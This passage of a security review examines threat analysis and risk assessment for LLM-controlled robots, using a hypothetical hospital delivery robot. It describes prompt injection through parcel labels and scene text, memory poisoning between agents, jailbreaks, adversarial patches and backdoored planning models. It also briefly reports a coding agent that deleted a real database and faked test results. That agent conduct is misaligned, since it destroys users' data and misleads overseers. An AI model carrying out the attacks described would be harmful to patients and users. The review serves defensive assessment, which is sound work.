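$I_{\text{supplier}}$ is the supplier's impact rating as a number. The base $b$ controls how strongly that rating affects the result, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. The coefficient $\gamma$ represents the vehicle, and for safety it adds a value for the type of vehicle to a value for its backup systems, each between 1 and 3. The carmaker then converts the result back into one of the four impact levels. Song and colleagues warn that impact levels are only ranks, so the number isn't a measurement, and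 that companies have to choose the coefficients themselves.

The case study applies the method to a control unit in a virtual electric car. Considering the unit alone, it rates the impact of a corrupted message as severe, because the message could cause unintended acceleration. For the whole car, it lowers the rating to major, because a central computer could detect the abnormal acceleration and limit it. The rating for a failed software update rises from negligible to major. The case study later uses a moderate impact for the corrupted message, which together with medium feasibility gives a risk value of 2. With a major impact, the standard's example matrix would have given 3, so a company that acts on values of 3 or more would have acted on the major rating but not the moderate one. The delivery robot has no central computer to catch such a fault, so there are no grounds for lowering a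 severe rating.

Song and colleagues also asked 12 experts to rate the method on a scale from 1 to 5. Consultants gave it an average of 4.69, and experts from suppliers, who would do much of the extra work, gave it 3.87. The experts judged a description and a virtual example, so their scores indicate that practitioners find the idea plausible but don't establish that the method produces better ratings.

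The information may be harder to get than to use. Grimm and colleagues report, drawing on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, that suppliers and customers usually share the bare minimum because TARA results are sensitive. They knew of no common format for exchanging these results. The standard provides for customers and suppliers to agree on their cybersecurity responsibilities, and Song and colleagues would extend this agreement to each TARA activity. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model probably has less bargaining power than a carmaker that orders a million control units.

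A more basic problem is that components can each pass their own tests and still fail together. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, calls for security evaluations that follow failures from one layer of a system to the next. The label attack is a failure of this kind, and tests of the camera or the motor controller alone would miss it.

The hospital could extend Breier and Hou's evidence rule from hardware to these assumptions, so that none of them lowers a risk value until someone has checked it in the robot itself.

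### Keeping the assessment current

All of these boundaries describe the robot at one point in time. UN Regulation 155, which governs vehicle cybersecurity, requires carmakers to keep their risk assessments current. Yet Grimm and colleagues found that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't explain how to update a TARA, apart from a side note that teams can revise threat scenarios when they evaluate new security information.

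The proposed rules link each kind of finding to the part of the analysis it affects. When someone discovers a weakness on a known attack path, the team rates that path's feasibility again. If no known path includes the weakness, the team has overlooked a threat and has to add it. An incident may show that a known damage scenario is worse than the team thought, in which case the team revises the impact rating, or it may reveal damage that nobody had considered. Software and hardware updates also trigger a review.

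A rating can become outdated even if the item doesn't change. In a worked example from *ACTISM*, one threat's risk rises from medium to high after a vulnerability is disclosed, although the assets, data flows and attack tree stay the same. For the delivery robot, the equivalent might be a researcher publishing a label wording that works on many models, so that the attacker no longer needs a week to find one.

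When the item does change, the team would like to redo only the affected parts of the analysis. Dantas and colleagues showed how this could work by adding software updates to the headlamp example. They described the architecture as logical rules, and a program searched for routes from outside the item to the updated control unit. It found three new attack paths, through the diagnostic socket, Bluetooth and the cellular connection. It also identified two possible places for a component that would block unauthorised changes. The example is small and the researchers designed it themselves, so it shows that partial re-analysis is possible but not how much work it would save on a real car.

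Yang and colleagues' tool, DefenseWeaver, has been used more in industry. It uses language models to build attack trees and rate them from a detailed description of the hardware and software, and engineers can reuse parts of an old tree after an update. In four car projects, penetration tests confirmed 11 attack paths that the tool helped identify. Some of the researchers work for security companies, one of which helped develop the tool. The confirmed paths are good evidence that the tool can find real attacks, but they don't show that it finds every rating that an update makes obsolete. It also needs exact component details, which a hospital won't have for a model that runs on someone else's servers.

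A re-assessment trigger works only if somebody notices the event. The hospital can require the provider by contract to announce model changes, and run its own label tests in case a change goes unannounced. It also has to avoid setting too many triggers. Qin and colleagues worry that operators will sign requests out of habit if the system asks too often, and suggest lighter approval for routine changes. The robot may save dozens of notes a day, so reopening the TARA for each one would be impractical. A workable rule might let notes record facts about places but require a review before any note can change who may give the robot orders.

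### Three changes to the delivery robot

The hospital can combine these approaches. It can use functions and authority to define the robot, data flows to find its interfaces, explicit assumptions for the model and named events to keep the analysis current. Its item definition might look like this.

| Part of the definition | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Function | Carry medicines and samples between the pharmacy and the wards when staff ask |
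| Authority | Drive in corridors and wards, call the lift, unlock its own drawer; never enter an operating theatre |
| Inside the boundary | The robot, its motor controller, the radio link, the hospital's server, the skill library and the saved notes |
| Outside but connected | The cloud model, other online services, the nurse's screen, the lift and maintenance equipment |
| Operating environment | Busy corridors with patients who can't step aside; only pharmacy staff put parcels in the tray |
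| Assumptions about the model | It may return any plan, including a harmful one; the provider announces replacements |
| Events that reopen the analysis | A new model, skill or body part; a note that changes who can give orders; a newly published attack; an incident |

Now suppose the provider replaces the model, the hospital adds a skill that opens electrically locked doors, and an engineer later fits an arm. The team would have to redo the following.

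| Part of the TARA | New model | Door-opening skill | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item definition | Only if the model brings new tools or data flows | Add the door system and the authority to use it | Add the arm, its controller and everything within reach |
| Damage and impact | Keep | Rate the harm an open door could cause | Redo for all harm through movement |
| Attack paths | Recheck paths through the model | Add paths that end at a door | Add paths that end at the arm; recheck where parcels come from |
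| Feasibility | Redo for every path through the model | Rate the new paths | Rate the new paths, and old ones where access has changed |

Changing the model doesn't affect the impact ratings, because the team already assumed that the model might return any plan. It also doesn't affect the feasibility of the maintenance-port attack, which bypasses the model. The label attack, however, needs a new feasibility rating. Suppose tests suggest that the new model resists simple wordings, and an attacker would now need an expert (6) and up to a month (4). With the 1 point for access to the tray unchanged, the total rises from 5 to 11, which still means high feasibility and a risk value of 5. If the expert needed up to six months (17), the total would be 24, feasibility would fall to low and the risk value would fall to 3. The team should add those extra points only after testing labels on the new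 model. It should also record the points alongside the risk value, which is already at its maximum and so can't show a change for the worse.

Adding a door-opening skill doesn't change the existing ratings for collisions in the corridor, but it means the robot can cause harm without hitting anybody. A thief might use a label to make it open the medicine store. If the team rates the loss of the drugs as major and the attack is as easy as the original label attack, the risk value is 4. If the robot can also open the outer door of a ward for patients with dementia, a patient could wander into traffic, which makes the impact severe and the value 5. Capping the robot's speed would reduce neither risk. If the agent had written the skill itself, as ASPIRE does, the hospital would need to do the same analysis before the skill entered the library.

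Adding the arm affects the most ratings. A parked robot used to be nearly harmless, but its arm can strike a nurse standing beside it, whatever limit the hospital has put on the wheels. Altered software loaded through the maintenance port might now move the arm too, so the impact of that attack should be reassessed even if its feasibility stays the same. If the robot picks up parcels from shelves, the assumption that only pharmacy staff supply them may no longer hold. The arm can also push open an unlocked door without calling the door-opening skill, so a rule that restricts only that skill would not prevent this.

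Feng and colleagues would class an arm that fits the robot's existing design as a reconfiguration rather than a transformation of the underlying hardware. This distinction is useful to engineers but is a poor guide to how much of the TARA to repeat. Fitting a planned arm may take an afternoon, but the team would still have to rate every movement that could now hurt someone. If the planning model's provider had assessed it only on wheeled robots, the hospital would also have to recheck the provider's assumptions for the new body.

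## How are the threats to such an agent found?

The hospital's team has defined its robot and can rate an attack once somebody has thought of it, but thinking of the attack is often harder. The team thought of the label attack early because prompt injection is well known, but a TARA cannot rate a threat that nobody wrote down. Researchers have proposed several ways to search for threats more systematically. One follows the data through the system, another starts with the people who could be hurt, and another works through a published list of threats.

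### Following the data

Nagaraja and colleagues begin with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that passes between them. Their ground robot is laid out much like the delivery robot. The outside parties are the user, the cloud model, a fixed camera that overlooks the workspace, an online information service and the physical surroundings.

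They then apply STRIDE, a checklist from software security named after the initials of six types of threat.

| Type | Meaning | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A false video source replaces the fixed camera |
| Tampering | Altering data or software without permission | An attacker changes a plan on its way from the cloud model |
| Repudiation | Acting in a way that nobody can later prove | After an accident, no record shows which instruction caused it |
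| Information disclosure | Revealing data to outsiders | An eavesdropper learns the robot's position |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | Jamming cuts the radio link |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A crafted image exploits a software flaw and runs the attacker's code on the server |

Which threat types apply depends on the part of the diagram. All six can apply to a process, for example, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service can apply to data in transit. In the version called STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines each data flow that crosses a trust boundary and the parties at its two ends. In the study, data flows cross the boundaries around the server and the robot at six points.

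| Crossing | What passes | One of the threats found there |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Tasks in, status reports out | Altered status reports hide unsafe behaviour from the operator |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans in | The server connects to a false model that returns the attacker's plans |
| Fixed camera and server | Video in | Edited frames remove a real obstacle |
| Online services and the server or cloud model | Maps, weather and other content in | A service's answer tells the model to disable obstacle avoidance |
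| Server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data in | An attacker replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Sound at the right frequency falsifies the motion sensor's readings |

The study sorts the threats into three categories, each drawn from a different public catalogue. Conventional cyber threats are attacks on networks and computers, such as stealing a password. Adversarial threats use crafted inputs to fool the models that interpret sensor data, and conversational threats use language to steer the planning model. The conventional threats come from ATT&CK and the adversarial ones from ATLAS, both published by the American non-profit MITRE. The conversational threats come from the Top 10 for LLM Applications by OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security.

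Threats from different categories can occur at the same crossing. On the radio link between server and robot, an attacker might alter a command, distort the sensor data so that the vision software misidentifies an object, or use text captured by the robot's camera to reach the prompt. The label attack uses this last method. If the hospital assigned the network to one group of specialists and the language model to another, both groups might fail to examine it.

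Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attack chains to show how a threat at one crossing causes harm at another. One begins when a user types a malicious instruction. The interface checks the instruction's format but can't detect malicious intent, so the instruction goes into the prompt, and the cloud model returns an unsafe plan that the server turns into commands. The design is weak because nothing between the user and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. A defender could stop this attack by reliably keeping the instruction out, preventing the model from producing an unsafe plan, or blocking the plan at the server. Checking the plan looks the most promising, since the checker doesn't have to recognise malicious language.

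Another chain starts with text placed in view of the fixed camera. The vision software includes this text in the scene description it gives the model. The weakness is the translation of images into language. A misleading sign could at most make an older robot's vision software misidentify something, but in this design it can change the whole plan.

In the remaining chain, the cloud model consults an online service while answering, and the service returns a false site policy that suspends obstacle avoidance. The weakness is that the server can't check this exchange because it has no access to it. The chain also reveals a gap in the method. The exchange is between two outside parties and crosses neither trust boundary, so a team that examined only the boundary crossings would have missed it. Nagaraja and colleagues included it because it affects the plan.

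Repudiation is a threat at every crossing because no component keeps tamper-evident logs. The hospital plans to reopen its analysis after an incident, but without such logs the team may not be able to tell whether a label, a nurse's request or a forged command made the robot hit a patient.

The diagram shows where an attacker could get in, but it doesn't give a systematic way to list who would be hurt or how badly. The study doesn't rate impact or feasibility, it covers only one robot, and its method hasn't been tried on a physical one. The diagram also depends on the robot's design, so a delivery robot that switches to an onboard model in the lift would need two diagrams. On a drone, the hardware is harder to tamper with, but forged satellite-navigation signals are a larger concern.

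### Starting with who could be hurt

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan et al., 2026), by researchers from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, presents a method called AgentHeLLM (Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants). Like a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the method separates an asset from the path by which someone attacks it. But it defines assets as things people value, such as their health, and treats components like memory or tools as part of the attack path.

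The analyst first lists the possible victims. In a car these are the driver and passengers, the people and organisations that someone could reach through the driver's accounts, other road users, and the carmaker and its service providers. For the driver and passengers, the method has seven assets inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

- life and bodily health
- mental and emotional well-being
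- privacy and personal data
- knowledge, thought and belief
- material and economic resources
- reputation and dignity
- social relationships and trust

Working through these produces damage scenarios that an engineer who starts with the motors would probably miss. The assistant might bombard a driver with questions on a motorway, give a false warning of engine failure, or announce a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues. None of these requires access to the steering or brakes, but the questions could cause a crash. Research that Stappen and colleagues cite found that a voice interaction can impair a driver's attention for up to 27 seconds after it ends.

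The attack paths come from a graph with two kinds of node. Actors, such as a user or an AI agent, can process information and respond to it, while data stores, such as a calendar or the agent's memory, only hold it. Four kinds of link connect the nodes. An actor can read from a store, write to a store, start a conversation with another actor, or respond in a conversation the other actor started.

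An attack on this graph may need two paths. The poison path carries the malicious content from the attacker to the victim. The trigger path leads someone to take an action that the poison path depends on, such as opening a conversation or reading a store where the content is waiting. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, the malicious content was an email in the victim's inbox, which did nothing until the user asked an ordinary question that led the assistant to retrieve it.

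In one of the method's damage scenarios, an attacker plants a rule in the assistant's memory that makes it send the car's location to a stranger whenever the temperature exceeds 25°C. If the attacker controls a restaurant's booking agent, the attack could go as follows.

1. The driver asks for a table, so the car's agent opens a conversation with the restaurant's agent. This is a trigger, because the restaurant's agent can't respond until someone has contacted it.
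2. The restaurant's agent confirms the booking and adds an instruction to remember the rule. The poison has now reached the car's agent.
3. The car's agent writes the rule to its long-term memory, where it has no effect until the agent reads it.
4. The restaurant's agent asks about the driver's usual preferences, which makes the car's agent look in its memory. This is another trigger.
5. The day is hot, so the car's agent follows the rule and sends the position.

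Checking identities wouldn't stop this attack. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for messages between agents, authenticates the sender but leaves the receiving agent to check the content. It also doesn't distinguish between a person's instructions and another agent's.

AgentHeLLM comes with an open-source program that searches the graph for the cheapest attack, using this formula for each step:

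$$\text{Cost(step)} = \text{Cost(push)} + \text{Cost(activation trigger)} + \text{Cost(consumption trigger)}$$

The push is the action that moves the poison forward. An activation trigger makes a link usable, as the booking does, and a consumption trigger makes someone read a store. If every action counts as 1 and the driver is already making a booking, the total is 3, for the reply, the write to memory and the later question. If no conversation is open, the attacker might have to send the driver an offer, which leads the driver to request a booking and the car's agent to contact the restaurant. These three actions raise the total to 6.

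The hospital can't convert such a total into an attack feasibility rating, because the total counts actions and the method treats every link as equally easy to exploit. A three-action attack on a well-protected model would therefore rank ahead of a six-action attack on a model that follows any instruction. The paths are still useful to a TARA because each one shows where a control could interrupt the attack. For example, the carmaker could keep text from other agents out of long-term memory.

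Stappen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a fixed set of agents and stores, so it doesn't cover an assistant that finds new agents while running. They haven't validated it on a production system. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the program handles stores that an agent checks automatically. It describes the program as handling an agent that regularly polls for new email, then lists that case among the exclusions.

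The more serious gaps for a robot are physical. The label could count as a data store that the robot reads, but the graph has no obvious place for a jammed radio link or a light shone at the camera. The method also focuses on harm to the main user, who owns the seven assets. In the hospital, the main user is the nurse at the screen, but the person most likely to break a hip is a patient who never spoke to the robot.

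### Working through a list of known threats

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) examines how fifteen threats to AI agents, already published by OWASP, would affect a vehicle. The vehicle in the paper has two agents. The Personal Agent talks to the user, remembers preferences and passes on goals, such as arriving quickly. The Driving Strategy Agent uses those goals and information about traffic and the road to propose actions, such as changing lanes. A deterministic safety check then tests each proposal against fixed limits. This division means no single part can interpret the user's wishes, choose a manoeuvre and approve it.

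The severity score has four components: the effect on safety, how hard the attack is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the vehicle's goals. Each gets 1 to 4 points, so totals run from 4 to 16. Totals up to 7 count as low, 8 to 10 as medium, 11 to 13 as high and 14 or more as critical. Eslami and Yu score every threat for human-driven and autonomous vehicles at three levels of agency, and three of those six settings appear here.

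| Threat | How it reaches the driving strategy | Human driver, low agency | Human driver, high agency | Autonomous, high agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | False memories pass for the user's preferences | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Tool misuse | An agent calls the wrong tool or trusts a manipulated result | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Privilege compromise | A component gives instructions beyond its authority | 6 | 12 | 14 |
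| Resource overload | A flood of requests makes planning hurried or incomplete | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Cascading hallucinations | Later reasoning builds on an invented detail | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Intent breaking | The Personal Agent passes on a goal the user never had | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | An agent's priorities drift away from the user's | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| Repudiation | Missing logs hide where an instruction came from | 5 | 10 | 13 |
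| Identity spoofing | An agent accepts a forged user or component | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| Overwhelming the human | Too many questions produce hasty answers | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Remote code execution | A compromised tool runs the attacker's code | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| Communication poisoning | False messages pass between the agents | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| Rogue agents | An agent serves the attacker while appearing to comply | 6 | 13 | 14 |
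| Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A user deliberately gives misleading instructions | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Human manipulation | An agent influences the user, whose answers then shape the plan | 7 | 12 | 12 |

Eslami and Yu print a total score of 13 for remote code execution with a human driver and high agency, but the four ratings add up to 14, which would make the threat critical instead of high. Their tables also contradict their conclusion that autonomous operation amplifies every threat. Human manipulation scores the same with and without a human driver at each level of agency. Overwhelming the human falls from 8 to 7 without a driver at medium and high agency, presumably because the person inside an autonomous vehicle has less to do.

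Adding the four ratings can also hide the one that matters most for safety. In an autonomous vehicle with low agency, missing logs and remote code execution both score 10, although Eslami and Yu give remote code execution the higher safety rating. None of the four ratings measures how feasible an attack is, so the total can't replace a TARA's risk value.

Eslami and Yu's attack chains are more informative than the totals. In one, an attacker adds a note to the Personal Agent's memory saying that the car shouldn't exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. The Personal Agent factors the note into later requests, even urgent ones, and the Driving Strategy Agent proposes lower speeds. The safety check approves these speeds because they break no physical limit. When the researchers tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, the target speed in one scenario fell from 80 to 40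 km/h.

Throughout the fifteen threats, the safety check similarly passes a plan that serves the wrong goal because the plan itself looks acceptable. Eslami and Yu describe the lower speeds as physically safe. That seems too generous, since a car doing 40 km/h in 80 km/h traffic could be a hazard. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be a false note that makes it take an hour to deliver an urgent blood sample without breaking its speed limit.

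An attacker can also mislead the agents without tampering with them. For example, a forged message from roadside equipment about a closed road reaches the Driving Strategy Agent as ordinary traffic information.

Eslami and Yu admit that real products may not keep the two roles as separate as their model does. Their model also leaves out problems that emerge when agents repeatedly adapt to each other, and differences in how companies build and train their AI models. An analysis that begins with a list of threats will tend to miss any that are not on the list. OWASP has since added two threats to its original fifteen, compromised suppliers and insecure protocols between agents. The supplier threat matters to a hospital that rents its planning model.

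### What the catalogues cover

The longer list, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes the seventeen threats with example attacks and countermeasures. It covers only threats that are new or different in agents and refers readers to other catalogues for ordinary software and AI weaknesses. Teams can find the relevant entries by checking whether the system plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, authenticates users or services, needs human involvement and has several interacting agents. The delivery robot meets every condition except the last, so these checks barely shorten the list. In one worked example, an attacker convinces the agent in a hypothetical smart-home camera system that unlocking the doors at night is normal.

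*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces a shorter list of ten risks and links most of them to real incidents. These incidents involve office assistants, coding tools and other software, so the list is of little help in identifying harm caused by movement.

Two MITRE catalogues, ATLAS and ATT&CK, describe what attackers do. *ATLAS* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems and groups them by what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as gaining access to a model. MITRE (2026) used it to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and to identify techniques that attackers depend on, so that defenders can concentrate on blocking them. ATT&CK covers conventional attacks and has separate parts for company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Nagaraja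 and colleagues used only the part for company networks. The industrial part concerns computers that run physical machinery, so a team assessing a robot's motor controller should probably consult it as well.

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method that divides an AI system into architectural layers. Its *Threat Taxonomy* combines OWASP's original fifteen threats with others for each layer, numbered T16 to T47, and a group of blind spots. OWASP's two newer threats are also numbered T16 and T17, so a team that records only "T16" or "T17" may not know later which threat it meant.

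*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored sixteen such frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work came first, with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers most of any single category of threat, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's score unless the percentage is a share of the available points rather than of the threats. An AI model generated the initial threats and a specialist reviewed them, so the benchmark has gaps of its own. It also concerns software agents, so even the leading score is weak evidence of how well OWASP's list covers threats to a robot.

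### Do the catalogues mix what is attacked with how?

Stappen and colleagues argue that existing catalogues confuse what is attacked with how it is attacked. They say that OWASP's agentic list has ten categories, of which seven are methods, two are consequences and one is both. But the list had fifteen entries and now has seventeen, and one of the two categories they call consequences, "Sensitive Information Disclosure", is not on it. That category comes from OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models.

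The accusation is much better supported than the count. Memory poisoning is a method, repudiation describes a lack of adequate records, and misaligned behaviour can arise without any attacker. The entries also overlap. In the smart-home example, OWASP classifies tricking an agent into clearing the intrusion logs as tool misuse, but classifies an attacker erasing the logs as repudiation.

Two OWASP publications from December 2025 classify the same two incidents differently. In one incident, someone inserted a destructive prompt into Amazon's Q coding assistant. In the other, Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results. The longer list treats both as supply chain attacks, whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the first as an example of tool misuse and the second as an example of a rogue agent.

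Other schemes have the same problem to some degree. In STRIDE, spoofing is an attacker's action, while information disclosure is a result. ATLAS groups its techniques more tidily, by the attacker's aim, but one of them is called "External Harms". AgentHeLLM's damage scenarios include "Delegated Action Abuse", which describes how an attacker exploits the agent rather than what the victim loses.

A mixed list works well enough as a reminder of attacks that people might forget, and OWASP advises teams to choose a threat-modelling method that suits their organisation. But a team that uses the list in place of an analysis may rate one attack twice under different names, or mark memory poisoning as done after considering only privacy.

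The hospital can avoid this by splitting each entry into the parts of a TARA. For memory poisoning, the asset is the saved delivery notes and the threat is a loss of their integrity. A false note that visitors at the main entrance may redirect parcels could lead to stolen medicines, while one saying that a crowded corridor is always empty could lead to a collision. Both notes might get in through the same parcel label, but the team would have to rate the impact of each separately and test separately whether the planning model accepts it.

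## Which attacks on robots and vehicles run by AI models have been shown to work?

The hospital's team now has a long list of threats but doesn't know which would work on a real robot. Researchers have carried out some of these attacks on real machines, while others have worked only in a simulator.

Liu and colleagues gathered 58 attack studies up to 15 August 2026, 30 of them from 2026. For each study, they recorded which parts of the system the attack involves and how the researchers tested it. At least 16 studies used a real robot, and 22 used only simulation. The other 20 are harder to classify because their entries mention "physical tests" or experiments on robot software without clearly naming a robot. The counts by part of the system are as follows.

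| Part of the system | Studies | With a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or typed instructions | 15 | 4 |
| Text and objects in the scene | 10 | 3 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 8 |
| Memory and retrieved data | 2 | 0 |
| Poisoned models | 16 | 7 |
| Robot software, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |

A study can appear in several rows, and the table leaves out parts further inside the robot, such as planning. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure academic interest, not danger. Researchers often study attacks on cameras partly because they are easy to measure.

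### What counts as a successful attack

An instruction can fool a robot's model without moving the robot. The model has to accept the malicious request, turn it into a plan that serves the attacker, and produce commands that the robot can carry out. Many attacks that succeed in text fail after that, because the target is out of reach, the robot lacks the skill or a collision limit intervenes. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend two separate success rates:

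$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i \models G_a] \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i^{\text{final}} \models G_a]$$

$N$ is the number of test tasks and $G_a$ is the attacker's goal. The first rate is the share of tasks in which the plan $p_i$ meets that goal, and the second is the share in which the final state of the world, $x_i^{\text{final}}$, meets it. Suppose the hospital tests 100 parcels with malicious labels. If 60 of them produce a plan to drive to the main entrance, but the robot gets there only 30 times, the planning rate is 60% and the execution rate is 30%.

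A study that counts every failure to refuse as a successful attack could report a still higher success rate for the same robot. Success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers measured the same stage, and even then the robots, tasks and attackers' access may differ. Liu and colleagues' list of studies gives each study's test setting but no success rates, so it shows where attacks have worked but not how often.

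### Spoken and typed instructions

In these attacks, the attacker uses the robot's normal channel for taking orders. Two studies from 2024 showed that this can work on real robots as well as in simulation. BadRobot, by Zhang and colleagues, showed that a model can refuse a request in words but still carry it out. RoboPAIR, by Robey and colleagues, automated the search for instructions that lead to unsafe behaviour, under several assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the system.

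Providers have since replaced many of the models of that period, and later researchers have mostly studied other attacks and other kinds of model. Blindfold (2026) works at the level of individual actions, so the language can look reasonable while the resulting behaviour is harmful. A filter that searches for dangerous words would do little to stop it. Its developers tested the attack in simulation and on a real robot. In a 2025 study, researchers attacked vision-language-action models through their instructions, also partly on real hardware. JailWAM (2026) is a similar attack, tested in simulation, on models that predict the future and choose actions together.

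These results show that attacks still work on models newer than those of 2024, but not whether newer planning models are harder to manipulate. Testing that would require running the same attacks on old and new models in the same robot.

An attacker can also do damage without making the robot do anything dangerous. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026), researchers exploited the robot's safety behaviour to make it keep refusing or stopping, and tested this with a real robot and with audio. The same attack on the delivery robot could leave an urgent blood sample stranded in a corridor.

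The most public demonstration took place in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), speech alone was enough to make a Go2 robot dog from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree attack a person. A stage demonstration proves that an attack is possible on that robot as configured that day, but it shows little about how reliably the attack works. It does show how little access an attacker may need, since anyone within earshot could attack a robot that takes orders from any voice.

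### Text and objects placed in the scene

The study closest to the hospital's label attack is *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), which tested printed instructions on a real robot controlled by a vision-language model. The attacker needs no account or password, only a reasonable guess at how the robot reads its surroundings. Other researchers have obtained similar results in simulated 3D environments. Researchers have also tried CHAI, a method for hijacking commands through visible text, in simulation and in physical scenes.

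Text like this is hard to screen for because it can look harmless. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sign that tells people to turn left, which the hospital wouldn't catch by blocking labels with alarming words.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) showed that, in a simulation of several robots working together, an instruction placed in the environment could also spread from one robot to the next. InfectBot, another study done in simulation, used one compromised robot to spread unsafe actions through the group. The hospital has only one robot, so these attacks matter to it only if it buys more and lets them share messages or notes.

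This evidence supports the team's decision to take the label attack seriously, but it doesn't determine the attack's score for the delivery robot. That robot converts the label to text before the planning model sees it, and it can act only through a fixed set of skills. Either feature could make the attack easier or harder than in the published tests, and the hospital can find out only by putting test labels in its own pharmacy tray.

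### Interference with cameras and other sensors

Half of the 58 studies involve attacks through the robot's cameras or other sensors. Their methods include altering the surface of objects, interfering with a sensor's signal and showing the camera a trigger for a model the attacker has already poisoned. At least seven use adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to make a model misinterpret images containing them. UPA-RFAS (2025) produced patches meant to work on many vision-language-action models, including ones not used to design them, and tested them on a real robot. DURA (2026) did the same with more natural-looking patches, which a passer-by would be less likely to notice.

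The attacks have different physical effects. FreezeVLA (2025) made models stop producing movement, though only in simulation, while DRIFT (2026) gradually pushed a robot's path off course in both simulation and physical tests. Phantom Menace (2026) interfered directly with sensors on real hardware instead of placing a pattern in front of them. VLAGuard (2026) ran the largest physical test with a stated size in Liu and colleagues' lists, with 2,000 real-world trials of a defence against patches that draw the model's attention away from its task.

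The main weakness of this evidence is the access that the attacks assume. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on the software that interprets camera images, and 20 of them assume that the attacker has full access to the model. Someone attacking the hospital's rented cloud model wouldn't have that access, so they would have to build the pattern on a different model and hope that it also worked on the hospital's.

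Li, Zheng and colleagues class 14 of the 29 attacks as physical, meaning that the attacker would alter an object or the light rather than the image file. But for four of these, the only test data listed comes from a driving simulator or a game engine. Such tests can vary the angle and distance, but they may leave out blur, automatic exposure or the wear on a printed sign.

Attackers can also interfere with sensors other than cameras. *From bits to atoms* describes how false laser returns can impair a vehicle's detection of obstacles and how forged satellite signals can corrupt its position estimate. These attacks predate language models and still apply to robots that use them. A better planning model does not protect against them if the position it receives is false but convincing.

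### Memory and retrieved data

Only two of the 58 studies cover this entry point, and neither clearly used a complete real robot. In one, which included some real-world tests, researchers poisoned a few of the worked examples that a planning model receives in its prompt. The model then wrote faulty programs when particular words or sights appeared, although nobody had altered the model itself. The other, CrossInject, fed a simulated agent misleading content through several kinds of input at once. (Attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, which the next section covers, also came through material the assistant retrieved.)

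This is a poor basis for rating memory attacks as unlikely. A malicious label works while the camera can see it, but a false note may affect every delivery until someone deletes it. Liu and colleagues add that an agent that summarises its own experiences may condense the false note into what looks like a lesson it learned. A test that ends after one task would miss these lasting effects, so the hospital would have to plant a note, let the robot run for days and then check whether the note still affected its plans.

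### Poisoned models

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The attacker must have influenced the model beforehand, through its training data, an add-on or a supplier, so a backdoor requires more access than an attack that uses a printed label. But ordinary testing is unlikely to find a good backdoor, because the model performs normally without the trigger.

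Researchers at Binghamton University demonstrated an attack in MuTRAP, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2026. According to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, they altered the language model that plans for a Segway-based mobile robot. When a request to cut an apple contained the trigger, the model replaced the last step of the plan. On video, the robot fetches the apple, picks up a plastic knife and brings it down on a fake hand. The video shows the physical consequence but not how often the attack works. The attack also works only if the trigger reaches the robot, so the attacker has to be present or get someone else to include it in a request.

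Other backdoors respond to things the robot sees. TrojanRobot put one in a perception model and tested it on a real robot, and GoBA used ordinary physical objects as triggers. In tests in simulation and on a real robot, INFUSE's backdoor survived later fine-tuning, the extra training a customer uses to adapt a bought model to its own tasks. A hospital that fine-tuned a bought model on its own deliveries therefore couldn't assume that this had removed any backdoor.

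For robots that predict the outcome of an action before choosing it, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, break a backdoor attack into five phases. The delivery robot doesn't work this way, but suppose a future version did:

1. Implantation. Someone slips doctored recordings into the training data, in which a certain kind of trolley goes together with a wrong turn.
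2. Dormancy. The model passes its tests, because none of them includes that trolley.
3. Activation. A trolley of that kind appears in the corridor.
4. Expression. The model predicts that the wrong turn is safe, and the robot takes it.
5. Reinforcement. The robot saves the turn as normal experience, which may then influence later training.

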